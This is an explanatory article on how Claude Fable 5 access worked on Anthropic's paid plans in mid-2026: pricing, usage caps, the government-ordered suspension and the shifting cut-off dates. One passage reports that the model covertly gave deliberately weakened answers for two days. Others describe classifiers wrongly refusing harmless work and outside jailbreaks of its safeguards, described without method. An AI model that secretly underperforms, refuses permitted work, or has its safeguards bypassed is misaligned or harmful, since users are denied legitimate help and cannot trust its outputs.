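# Claude Fable 5 on paid plans: the access rules of July 2026 and how they came about

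## Claude plans, usage limits and the Fable 5 model

On July 20, 2026, Anthropic made its Claude Fable 5 model a lasting part of the Max and Team Premium plans, whose subscribers may use up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro and Team Standard plans could keep using the model only by paying for their usage, and Anthropic offered them a one-time $100 credit. Through July 19, a temporary promotion had included the model in those plans too, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*.

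### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude is a family of large language models that Anthropic sells in classes. Haiku is the cheapest, Sonnet is in the middle, and Opus was the top class on general sale until June 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic began giving a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software through Project Glasswing. The company did not release it more widely because its ability to find and exploit software flaws could make cyberattacks much easier. Anthropic hoped to release "Mythos-class" models to all users once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse.

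Claude Fable 5 was the first such release, on June 9, 2026. The Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5 the same day. The two share the same weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training that determine how it responds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with them, describes them as two configurations of a single model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Some of these are lifted in Mythos 5, which only approved organisations can use. The subscription rules apply only to Fable 5.

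For subscribers, the relevant comparison was with Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model on general release until that day. At the launch, Anthropic claimed that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grew with the length and complexity of the task. The scores mostly fit that claim. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems from actively maintained software projects, Fable 5 solved 80 percent and Opus 4.8 solved 69.2 percent. FrontierCode, a harder benchmark from the AI company Cognition, gives the model a code repository and a description of one issue. The model works alone and has to deliver a change that passes hidden tests and meets further criteria for code quality. On the benchmark's Diamond subset, Fable 5 scored 29.3 percent, more than double the 13.4 percent of Opus 4.8. The gap was about ten points on OfficeQA Pro, a test of professional work (57.9 against 48.1),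 and 1.6 points on OSWorld-Verified, in which models operate a computer.

The payments company Stripe, an early customer, said it used Fable 5 to carry out a migration across a codebase of 50 million lines in one day. Stripe estimated that the work would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand.

The gap is smaller on an outside index. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index, four points above second-placed Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Fable 5 also led the firm's test of factual recall, but ranked only 15th on a measure of how often a model says it doesn't know instead of giving a wrong answer. People who ask short everyday questions would probably notice less difference between the two models than people who hand over a day's programming.

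### When Opus 4.8 answers instead

Subscribers who select Fable 5 sometimes get an answer from a different model. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, screen requests for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor. When a classifier flags a request in the Claude apps, Opus 4.8 answers it and the app tells the user. Developers who reach the model through their own software get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

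Anthropic said that less than 5 percent of sessions involved any fallback on average, and acknowledged that its cautiously tuned classifiers caught some harmless requests. The rate varied widely between users. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, whatever their purpose. Some kinds of programming also triggered the classifiers often. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, 20.9 percent of Fable 5's trials fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3 there, closer to Opus 4.8's 82.7 than to Mythos 5's 88.0, an exception that R&D World (2026) also noted in its comparison of the models. Fable 5 was therefore much less useful to a biologist or a security engineer than its headline scores suggest.

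For the first two days, the safeguard on AI development made Fable 5 give deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Developers and researchers objected loudly, and by June 11 Anthropic had replaced the hidden weakening with the visible fallback it used for the other subjects.

### The paid plans in July 2026

When the July terms appeared, Anthropic sold two plans to individuals. Pro cost $20 a month and Max cost $100 or $200, depending on the tier (Willison, *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, 2026). Organisations could buy a Team plan, with standard seats at $25 a month and premium seats at $125, or 20% less with annual billing. Anthropic had lowered the seat prices in January (*Updates to Claude Team*, 2026).

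The higher-priced plans mainly offered more use. Anthropic states their allowances as multiples of the Pro allowance rather than as a quantity of text. The multiples below come from Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* and *What is the Team plan?*, and the prices are for US customers before tax.

| Plan | Monthly price | Use per five-hour session (Pro = 1) | Fable 5 from July 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
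| Pro | $20 | 1 | Pay by use |
| Max, lower tier | $100 | 5 | Up to half of the weekly limit |
| Max, upper tier | $200 | 20 | Up to half of the weekly limit |
| Team Standard | $25, or $20 on annual billing | 1.25 | Pay by use |
| Team Premium | $125, or $100 on annual billing | 6.25 | Up to half of the weekly limit |

With monthly billing, every plan cost $20 per Pro-sized session allowance, except the upper Max tier, which cost $10. A subscriber on the lower Max tier therefore bought five times the Pro allowance at the same rate. The July 20 rules added a difference in what the allowance covered, because Pro subscribers could no longer use theirs for Fable 5.

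Two people on the same Team plan may have different terms for Fable 5, because an organisation can mix standard and premium seats. Each member has a separate allowance that colleagues cannot use.

News reports that "paid subscribers" got Fable 5 blur this line. The model is *available* on every paid plan, in the sense that anyone on one can select it and pay. Only some plans *include* it in the subscription price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* draws the same line through the older Enterprise contracts that charge by the seat: premium seats include the model and standard seats do not. Enterprise customers on usage-based contracts pay for everything they consume, and people on the free plan cannot use Fable 5. (Anthropic later added a plan called Ultra above Max, which did not exist in July.)

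### The weekly limit and the five-hour limit

A Claude subscription has a fixed price, but two limits on use apply at the same time. The five-hour limit restricts short bursts of use. Its period starts with the subscriber's first message, and the full allowance returns five hours later. The weekly limit covers total use across all Claude models and resets at a fixed day and time that Anthropic assigns to each account. Reaching the weekly limit can therefore mean waiting days rather than hours. Use of the web app, the desktop app and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, counts toward the same limits.

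Under both limits, each message uses up the allowance in proportion to the work needed to answer it, according to Anthropic's guide for government customers. A short question in a new conversation uses very little. Long conversations and large attachments use more, as does a higher effort setting, which makes the model reason longer before it answers. Fable models use up the allowance faster than other Claude models.

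That makes it hard to tell how many tasks a limit allows. Before Fable 5 existed, Anthropic estimated that the lower Max tier allowed at least 225 messages every five hours and the upper tier at least 900. Those figures assumed fairly short conversations with one of the less demanding models, so they are a poor guide to what a Max subscriber can do with Fable 5. From May 13 to August 31, 2026, a promotion also raised the weekly limit in Claude Code, but not the five-hour limit.

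### Tokens and API prices

Customers who are billed by use pay for tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that one token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. The model reads input tokens, which include attached documents and the conversation so far, and writes output tokens, which include the reasoning it produces to reach an answer. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on both models compared here.

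Anthropic's standard prices are those for the API (application programming interface), which developers use to connect their own software to Claude. Through the API, Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the $5 and $25 charged for Opus 4.8. The discounted rates for stored text and for batches of non-urgent requests in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) are also twice as high for Fable 5. Fable 5 was still less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

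An example from Anthropic's price documentation gives a sense of scale. It assumes a one-hour coding session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, roughly 37,500 words read and 11,000 written. At API prices the tokens cost:

- on Opus 4.8, $0.25 for input and $0.375 for output, or about 63 cents in all;
- on Fable 5, $0.50 for input and $0.75 for output, or $1.25 in all.

Fable 5 costs twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it may not cost twice as much per task. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, argued in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the better model gives customers a "lower overall cost per task". With the same mix of input and output, that is true only if Fable 5 uses fewer than half the tokens Opus 4.8 would need, including its failed attempts. This is plausible for hard programming, since Fable 5 at medium effort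 beat every other model at any effort setting on FrontierCode. If both models can answer a question equally well at similar length, the customer pays about twice as much for Fable 5.

### Usage credits and the flat subscription

Usage credits are prepaid money that a subscriber can spend on Claude beyond what the plan covers, at API prices and on top of the monthly fee. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* says their ordinary purpose is to let people keep working after they reach a limit. Subscribers can set a monthly spending cap or have the system buy more credits automatically when the balance runs low. Credits work only with an active paid plan. Anthropic also sells them in discounted bundles. The largest offers $1,000 of credits for $700, which lowers the effective price of Fable 5 to $7 and $35 per million tokens.

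Since July 20, Pro and Team Standard subscribers have needed credits for any use of Fable 5, even in a week when they have barely used their allowance. Max and Team Premium subscribers need credits for Fable 5 only after reaching a limit.

Subscribers pay a flat fee however much they use Claude, up to a limit, so Anthropic bears the cost of each additional question. API customers pay for every token they use. This difference helps explain why Anthropic, which expected demand for Fable 5 to be "very high, and difficult to predict", opened the model fully to API customers from the first day but planned only staged access for subscribers.

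The change of system is large for Pro subscribers, because their $20 monthly fee does not cover Fable 5. At API prices, $20 pays for 16 coding sessions like the example above on Fable 5, or 32 on Opus 4.8. A Pro subscriber who wants 16 sessions on Fable 5 therefore pays $20 for the plan and, once any free credit is gone, another $20 for the tokens.

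## The June launch and the government-ordered suspension

The split between Pro and Max was not part of the original plan. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, it gave every paid plan the same access and intended to withdraw it from all of them two weeks later. On the fourth day, a government order suspended access, and nobody outside the government's approval process could use the model again until July 1.

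### The staging plan of June 9

Customers who paid by use had full access from the first day. For subscribers, Anthropic announced a rollout in stages:

- From June 9 through June 22, the Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans would include Fable 5 at no extra cost.
- On June 23, Anthropic would remove the model from those plans, and subscribers would need usage credits to keep using it. The company would extend the included period if it had enough computing capacity.
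- At some later point, once capacity allowed, Anthropic aimed to make Fable 5 a standard part of subscriptions again.

The last stage had no date. The launch terms also did not mention a separate cap on Fable 5, so subscribers could apparently use their whole weekly limit on it during those two weeks, before the 50 percent cap was introduced.

Anthropic also promised to tell users about any changes in advance. It could do that for its own capacity decisions, but it did not control the government-ordered suspension on June 12.

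### How an order about foreign nationals became a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Export controls restrict which foreign countries and people may receive a product or technology. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department.

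The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (CADE Project, 2026) notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

Blocking users abroad would therefore not have been enough. The order covered a French engineer living in California but not an American living in Paris. To block only the people it covered, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify that in real time. The order took effect immediately, which left no time to build a verification system. So Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including US citizens. The other Claude models stayed available, and subscribers could go back to Opus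 4.8.

Anthropic seems to have had a few hours' warning. The administration contacted the company at about 1:15 p.m. that day and gave it roughly 90 minutes to take the models offline, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026). That deadline would have passed well before the directive arrived, so the first contact was most likely a request. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 6 The Return of the King* (2026), the government told Anthropic to take Fable 5 down on its own, Anthropic replied that the concern was misplaced, and the government then imposed the controls. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) likewise cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily.

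Users had no time to prepare for the suspension. Developers' automated work stopped mid-task, and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality.

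### The dispute over the safeguards

The directive followed a report in which Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Bove reported that the administration feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, meaning bypass their protections against malicious use. Anthropic said that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter it received contained no specifics. The company had to work out the government's concerns from conversations and from the report.

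The concern had a real basis. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards keep Fable 5 users from those abilities. At launch, Anthropic had also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards a "universal" jailbreak during a brief test. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, while a narrow one unlocks little more than a single behaviour.

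Anthropic argued that the Amazon finding was narrow and exposed nothing dangerous. It accepted that no developer could currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. But it found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do what Fable 5 had done in the report. If so, an attacker would have gained nothing by using Fable 5. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. It objected to recalling a widely used model over one narrow finding, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

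The public evidence favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from the company itself. By mid-June the Commerce Department had not disclosed which weakness it was worried about. Anthropic had some outside support, with more than 100 cybersecurity experts demanding a reversal within three days, according to *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026). The government's own technical evaluators, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested the original and revised safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook whom Mowshowitz quoted at length, took this to mean that the whole episode had been unnecessary.

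### The lifting of the controls

Anthropic met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. On June 26, the department let Anthropic restore it, but only to an approved group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. In a letter that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress".

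Axios reported on June 27 that Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the National Security Agency. Three days later, the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement for both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* credits Reuters with the first report). Lutnick wrote publicly that the work had ensured "alignment across the US Government". Mowshowitz took this to mean that several agencies had signed off, which fits the Axios account.

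Anthropic committed to giving government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It also committed to notifying officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and providing computing power for government tests. The hope was that such problems would surface before a release, when customers did not yet depend on the model.

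Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under the draft, severity depends on how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first criterion, because weaker models gave the same results. In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for judging whether the finding was serious.

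On July 1, Fable 5 returned worldwide on Claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's agent for general office work) and the Claude Platform, where developers use the API. Access through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry followed soon after, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

### The cost of the stricter classifier

The model returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic had worked with the government to train. It blocked the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

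Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones, because a classifier that blocked only clearly dangerous requests would miss disguised ones. It calls this a safety margin. A minor jailbreak may then unlock something in the margin without unlocking anything seriously harmful. The margin for Fable 5 was already larger at launch than for any earlier Claude model, and the June classifier further restricted what ordinary users could do.

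Blocked requests still went to Opus 4.8. The change probably mattered little to subscribers who used Fable 5 to write emails or analyse spreadsheets. It mattered more to programmers, because Fable 5 had some of its largest leads over Opus 4.8 in difficult software work. If their debugging sessions kept falling back to Opus 4.8, they had little reason to choose the more expensive model.

It is unclear how often this happened, because Anthropic's figure of less than 5 percent of sessions dated from the launch and the company did not publish a new one with the stricter classifier. Some users complained of false alarms on tasks other than coding. One, quoted by Mowshowitz, had asked Fable 5 to mark up a contract for real estate software and called the model "even more useless now". Within days of the return, some users also reported that the model's performance had degraded, though it is impossible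 to tell from such reports whether the model had changed or fallbacks had become more frequent.

Stamos expected lasting damage. He argued that US developers would now have to refuse legitimate security work much more often, and that security companies building products for others would turn to Chinese models. Mowshowitz thought this was overstated. He expected the safeguards to be most annoying in early July and to loosen as the government became less alarmed. Until then, he argued, users should accept the restricted Fable 5, since the alternative was not having it at all. Anthropic said it would refine the classifier over the following weeks to reduce false alarms.

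### Lost days and refunds

The original window ran for 14 days, from June 9 through June 22. Subscribers had the model for the first three days and for part of the fourth, until the shutdown. They lost the other ten days. The suspension lasted past June 23, so the planned switch to usage credits did not happen on schedule.

| Dates | Subscriber access planned on June 9 | Actual subscriber access |
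|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | Included | Included until the shutdown on June 12 |
| June 13–22 | Included | None |
| June 23–30 | Usage credits | None |
| July 1–7 | Usage credits | Included, up to half of the weekly limit |

On June 27, Axios reported that it was still unclear whether subscribers would get their included period back. When Anthropic announced the model's return, it said that Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans would include Fable 5 through July 7. This restored seven of the ten lost days, and TweakTown complained about the shortfall in its headline, *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*. Heavy users also got less Fable use per day, because the model was now limited to half of the weekly allowance. Seven days in July therefore covered at most as much use as three and a half days under the June terms.

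Subscribers eventually gained days of access overall, because Anthropic extended the July window through July 19. They did not know this on July 1, when they had to decide whether to keep a plan they might have bought for Fable 5. By then, someone who had upgraded from Pro to the lower Max tier at the launch was paying $80 more a month and had had access to the model for four days.

Some of those customers could reportedly get prorated refunds. Tech Jack Solutions, citing Forbes, said the refunds were for people who had upgraded to Pro, Max or Team between June 9 and June 14, provided they cancelled by June 20, but it could not confirm the dates on an official Anthropic page. Happy Mag's *A Four-Day Fable* reported much the same offer. On these terms, people who had subscribed before the launch were not eligible, and the deadline fell ten days before anyone knew the model was coming back.

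Customers in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom could also seek a refund under the general rules in Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan*, which allow one within 14 days of purchase, reduced according to use. The June 30 announcement offered subscribers who kept their plans the new period of included access, but no refund or credit for the lost days.

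## Three cut-off dates in July

Subscribers regained access on July 1, initially until July 7. Anthropic extended that deadline twice, to July 12 and then to July 19, each time on the day it was due to expire. On July 17, instead of setting a fourth date, it announced lasting rules that would start on July 20.

### The terms of promotional access

From July 1, all Pro, Max and Team subscribers, and people with premium seats on seat-based Enterprise plans, could use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable 5 at no extra cost. They didn't have to activate anything. Sharma (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* that those who reached the cap could buy usage credits to stay on Fable 5, or switch to another Claude model and use the rest of their weekly allowance.

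According to Techzine's *Fable 5 promotion extended, GPT-5.6 on the way*, the five-hour limit also applied, so subscribers could not use the whole Fable share in one sitting. The share was also a cap within the normal weekly allowance, which other models drew on too. Someone who had already used 70 percent of the week's allowance on Opus 4.8 had 30 percent left for Fable 5.

The June launch terms had included no such share and had promised two weeks instead of one. Mehta (2026), in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, took the shorter window as a sign that a permanent return might be some way off. Max subscribers got permanent access 13 days later, sooner than that forecast suggested.

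Pro and Max subscribers both had promotional access to Fable 5, and the planned cut-off was the same for both. If Anthropic had kept to July 7, a Max subscriber paying $200 a month would have lost the model at the same time as a Pro subscriber paying $20. Max subscribers would have lost more usage, because their allowance was larger. Both groups would have kept Opus 4.8, Haiku 4.5 and the newly launched Sonnet 5.

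### How the dates moved

The table shows what Anthropic announced each time and how long subscribers had before the previous terms ended. Each cut-off was at midnight Pacific time at the end of the day shown.

| Announcement | Channel | Included access until | What was due next | Time left before the previous cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | Company blog | July 7 | Usage credits on all these plans | None running; the model was offline |
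| July 7 | Help page | July 12 | Usage credits on all these plans | A few hours |
| July 12 | X and help page | July 19 | Usage credits on all these plans | At least two hours, less eight minutes |
| July 17 | X | No end date on Max and Team Premium; July 19 on Pro and Team Standard | Usage credits on Pro and Team Standard only | Two days |

Subscribers had a week's warning of the first cut-off date, July 7. On July 3, Mangalam (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5 is leaving subscriptions, but maybe not for good* that the model would leave the plans after that date and might return when capacity allowed. Early on July 7, Pacific time, the technology site Android Authority published Mehta's report that Fable 5 would stop working with readers' subscriptions at midnight. This was accurate at the time, but less than 14 hours later the same site published Sharma's report of the extension.

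The second extension, to July 19, followed the same pattern. Android Authority's *Claude just delayed the Fable 5 paywall again* (2026) reported it at 10:08 p.m. Pacific time on July 12 (1:08 a.m. Eastern on July 13), almost two hours before the cut-off. The terms did not change. Anthropic also kept the weekly limits in Claude Code 50 percent higher until July 19, and eventually extended that increase to the end of August.

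Anthropic announced the extension before the cut-off passed. Android Authority's report predates the cut-off, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted the announcement in a post dated July 12. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Extends Claude Fable 5 Access To July 19 Amid User Backlash* puts the announcement in the early hours of July 13, shortly after the cut-off, which would have meant a brief gap in access. Time zones probably explain the mistake, since the newspaper is Indian and July 13 begins in India when it is 11:30 a.m. on July 12 in California.

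By then few people trusted the new date. Android Authority listed July 19 as the cut-off and added that another change would not be surprising. Five days later Anthropic announced the July 20 rules on X, in a short statement that Willison reproduced the next day. Pro and Team Standard subscribers did lose included access on July 19, which had not happened on the two earlier cut-off dates.

### What the notice was worth

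In June, Anthropic had promised to communicate changes to subscriber access ahead of time, "so users know where things stand". In July it kept the first half of that promise. It announced every change before the old terms ran out, even if only by hours, and no subscriber lost Fable 5 without warning. The two late changes also extended a free offer, which does much less harm at the last minute than ending one.

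The second half of the promise was kept less well. Before July 17, subscribers could never count on more than about a week of included access, even though the plans run by the month. Someone whose lower-tier Max plan renewed on July 8 paid $100 for a month in which Anthropic had guaranteed Fable 5 for five days, but ended up having the model for the whole month. A Pro subscriber who renewed on the same day paid $20 with the same guarantee and got 12 days. Neither could have known the outcome in advance, because Anthropic had not yet said that it would treat the two plans differently.

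The late extensions also helped people unequally, because weekly limits reset on different days for different accounts. The first extension ran for five days, from Wednesday, July 8, to Sunday, July 12. A subscriber whose week began on Monday, July 6, and who rushed to use the entire Fable share before Tuesday's deadline would have gained nothing from the extension, because the next share was due on Monday, July 13, a day after the new cut-off. Another subscriber with the same reset day who had ignored the deadline would still have had the full share to use.

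Some of them may have been lucky, because Anthropic reset users' limits around the time of the second extension, which restored the usage they had already used up. But nobody could have planned for the reset either.

A few days' notice matters more to some subscribers than to others. Someone who asks Fable 5 an occasional question can switch to Opus 4.8 with a click. A programmer partway through a long project has to decide whether to finish it early, budget for API prices or hand it to a weaker model. A team administrator may need to get approval for spending on credits. These people had to prepare for July 7 and then for July 12, and both times they turned out not to need the preparation.

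### How subscribers reacted

The complaints changed over the two weeks. At first, subscribers objected to the cut-off itself because they were already paying for Claude and would have to pay again for its best model. Android Authority compared this to subscribing to Amazon Prime Video and then having to rent the one film you wanted to see. After the second extension, the Free Press Journal found that people welcomed the extra days, but several users on X criticised the string of short renewals. In one widely shared reaction, a user asked why Anthropic didn't simply make Fable 5 a permanent part of the plans.

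The deadlines also affected how people used the model. On July 20, Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026) described how people had rushed to try it while the dates kept moving. Others apparently put off trying it because its availability was so confusing, and the site's July 13 report was written for them. Both reactions make sense. People with a task at hand had reason to hurry, while people who would have had to build a habit or workflow around the model had little reason to start when it might cost extra within days.

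Willison thought the damage went further. In his July 12 post he argued that OpenAI, which had released a rival model three days earlier, was "winning users simply due to the uncertainty that surrounds Fable access". He wanted Anthropic to keep the model in the plans permanently. His claim about OpenAI is plausible, because a subscriber choosing between two similar products has good reason to prefer the one whose terms will still hold next month. But he had no figures on how many people had switched or why. OpenAI was also loosening its own limits that weekend, and this and the new model would probably have attracted users even if Anthropic's terms had been settled.

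The evidence about the general mood is thin too. Sharma's article has the word "backlash" in its headline, but it quotes no subscriber and gives no number of complaints. The Free Press Journal relied on several posts on X and one popular reaction. People who post about a usage limit are probably the ones who reach it, and they may have little in common with a Pro subscriber who asks a few questions a day. These reports show that some heavy users were annoyed, but not how many subscribers were or whether many cancelled.

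### Why Anthropic kept moving the date

Anthropic replied to the complaints by saying that it extended access as it secured capacity. The launch terms had also tied any extension to capacity. According to Willison, Anthropic wanted a better idea of demand and available computing power before it committed to keeping the model cheap for subscribers. On that account, the short extensions were cautious, since each committed the company to only a few more days of heavy use and it could still stop if the load became too great.

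Capacity may well have determined how long Anthropic was willing to extend access, but it doesn't explain why subscribers heard about both extensions on the last day. Perhaps the company decided that late. The Free Press Journal noted in mid-July that Anthropic had not publicly detailed its reasons for the successive short extensions. Other observers suspected commercial motives, and The Decoder's *Anthropic extends free Fable 5 access for subscribers* called the second extension a likely response to pricing pressure from OpenAI. Both explanations could be true, since Anthropic could have found spare capacity and also had a new reason to use it for subscribers.

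If Anthropic was using July to measure demand, the moving deadlines made two weeks of use a poor guide to what subscribers would do with permanent access. Some were hurrying to use a model they expected to lose, which would push use above its normal level, though the 50 percent cap limited this effect. Others were waiting for the terms to settle, which would reduce use.

Subscribers had only hints about Anthropic's longer-term plans for the model. On June 24, while the suspension was still in force, wording appeared in Claude Code that suggested lasting inclusion in the plans. This was weak evidence, since software often contains text for offers that a company later changes or abandons. In early July, Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, indicated on X that Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 to the standard plans when "capacity allows". That came from a named employee, but it repeated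 the condition from the launch and gave no date. Neither hint suggested that Anthropic would include the model in Max and Team Premium but not in Pro or Team Standard, so a Pro subscriber who waited because of them would have been disappointed on July 17.

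## How the 50 percent limit works on Max and Team Premium

Since July 1, Max and Team Premium subscribers had been able to spend up to half of their weekly limit on Fable 5. The July 20 rules kept that share and removed its end date. Pro and Team Standard subscribers lost the included share. The table shows Anthropic's rules for each paid plan, including older Enterprise contracts that charge by the seat.

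| Plan or seat | Fable 5 use covered by the subscription | Further Fable 5 use |
|---|---|---|
| Max, both tiers | Up to 50 percent of the weekly limit | Usage credits |
| Team Premium | Up to 50 percent of the weekly limit | Usage credits |
| Premium seat, seat-based Enterprise | Up to 50 percent of the weekly limit | Usage credits |
| Pro | None | Usage credits |
| Team Standard | None | Usage credits |
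| Standard seat, seat-based Enterprise | None | Usage credits, if the organisation has enabled them |
| Usage-based Enterprise | None | API prices, as for every model |

Eligible Pro and Team Standard subscribers also got the one-time $100 credit, but standard Enterprise seats did not qualify. The same rules apply in the web, mobile and desktop apps, Cowork and Claude Code. On Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation can switch Fable models off, so a premium seat does not guarantee access.

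### One allowance with two ceilings

Call the weekly limit W, the part of it a subscriber has spent on Fable models F, and the part spent on all other Claude models O. Two conditions apply at once:

- F ≤ 0.5 × W
- F + O ≤ W

The July 20 rules set no such cap on other models. However, *Claude Code limits, explained*, a guide on ccclub.dev from the maker of a usage tracker, reports that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code also mentions separate weekly limits on Opus and Sonnet. Where no Opus limit applies, a Max subscriber can use the whole weekly allowance on Opus 4.8 but only half of it on Fable 5. Someone who bought Max only for Fable 5 therefore can't use the other half unless they accept another model.

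A subscriber who reaches the Fable cap can pay for more Fable use with credits or switch to another Claude model and continue within the plan. Switching has a small drawback in Claude Code. Each model keeps a separate cache of the conversation, which lets it reread old text with less processing. According to ccclub.dev, the new model therefore has to process the whole conversation from the start. Switching between tasks requires less reprocessing than switching in the middle of a long one.

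Suppose that W is 100 units, that no separate Opus limit applies, and that a typical programming job uses one unit on Opus 4.8 and k units on Fable 5. With k = 2, which is an assumption, the week could go in several ways:

- A subscriber who uses only Opus 4.8 gets 100 jobs.
- A subscriber who starts with Fable 5 gets 25 Fable jobs for the first 50 units, and then 50 Opus jobs for the rest.
- A subscriber who has already spent 70 units on Opus 4.8 has 30 left, enough for 15 Fable jobs.

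In the last case, the subscriber runs out of weekly allowance after spending 30 units on Fable 5, short of the 50-unit cap. The cap limits Fable use but doesn't reserve any allowance for it. In general, a subscriber who has spent O units on other models and nothing yet on Fable can run 50/k Fable jobs if O is 50 or less, and (100 − O)/k if O is more than 50. The full Fable share is therefore available only to subscribers who haven't already spent more than half of the week's allowance on other models.

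Programmers can make the Fable share last longer by dividing work between models. In Claude Code, a main session on Fable 5 can plan a job and hand parts of it to subagents, helper sessions that can run on a cheaper model. If Fable 5 does 40 percent of each job and Opus 4.8 does the rest, a job uses 0.8 units of the Fable share and 0.6 units of other allowance. The 50 units then cover 62 jobs instead of 25, and total use stays below 100 units. This assumes that dividing the job adds no work and that Anthropic counts each helper's use under the helper's own model. mcp.directory's *Fable 5 in Claude Code*, a guide from June, quotes a Reddit user who let Fable 5 direct subagents on the mid-priced Sonnet model and noticed no loss of quality. That is one person's impression, but the method saves enough of the Fable share to be worth trying.

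The safety fallback can also move work to Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, the session then stays there until the user switches back, according to the same guide. A user who misses the notice may draw on the general allowance for hours while most of the Fable share goes unused.

### How much faster Fable 5 uses the allowance

Anthropic has not published k. It says only that Fable models use up the limits "faster than other Claude models". The figure of two comes from launch coverage such as mcp.directory's guide, which said that Fable 5 drained subscriptions "roughly twice as fast" because its API price was twice that of Opus 4.8.

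That is a reasonable starting point, but it assumes that Anthropic's subscription meter weights the models in line with their API prices and that both models use the same number of tokens for the job. If Fable 5 used only three quarters as many tokens, k would be 1.5 and the Fable share would cover 33 jobs. If it reasoned at length and used one and a half times as many, k would be 3 and the share would cover 16. Anthropic argued at the launch that some jobs cost less overall on Fable 5, and for those k would be below 1.

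Anthropic's *Models, usage, and limits in Claude Code* gives another reason to treat the price ratio as rough. It says Opus costs "several times more per turn" than Sonnet. When Fable 5 launched, Opus 4.8 cost only about 1.7 times as much per token as Sonnet 4.6. The advice may be older than those prices, but a stronger model can also write and reason more in each turn, which would make the gap in use wider than the gap in price.

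No public measurement compares Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on the same subscription jobs. The nearest evidence comes from heavy users. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), an article published on July 10, describes a Chinese blogger called Kazike, who had the $200 Max plan and used 73 percent of a five-hour allowance on three Fable 5 tasks, one of them unfinished. Kazike had never run short on Opus 4.8. The mcp.directory guide quotes a subscriber on the $100 tier who left Fable 5 running over breakfast and found the five-hour allowance empty about 30 minutes later. The subscriber was running two sessions in parallel at the highest effort setting, which would have used up the allowance quickly on any model. Neither user repeated the work on Opus 4.8, so k cannot be calculated from these reports.

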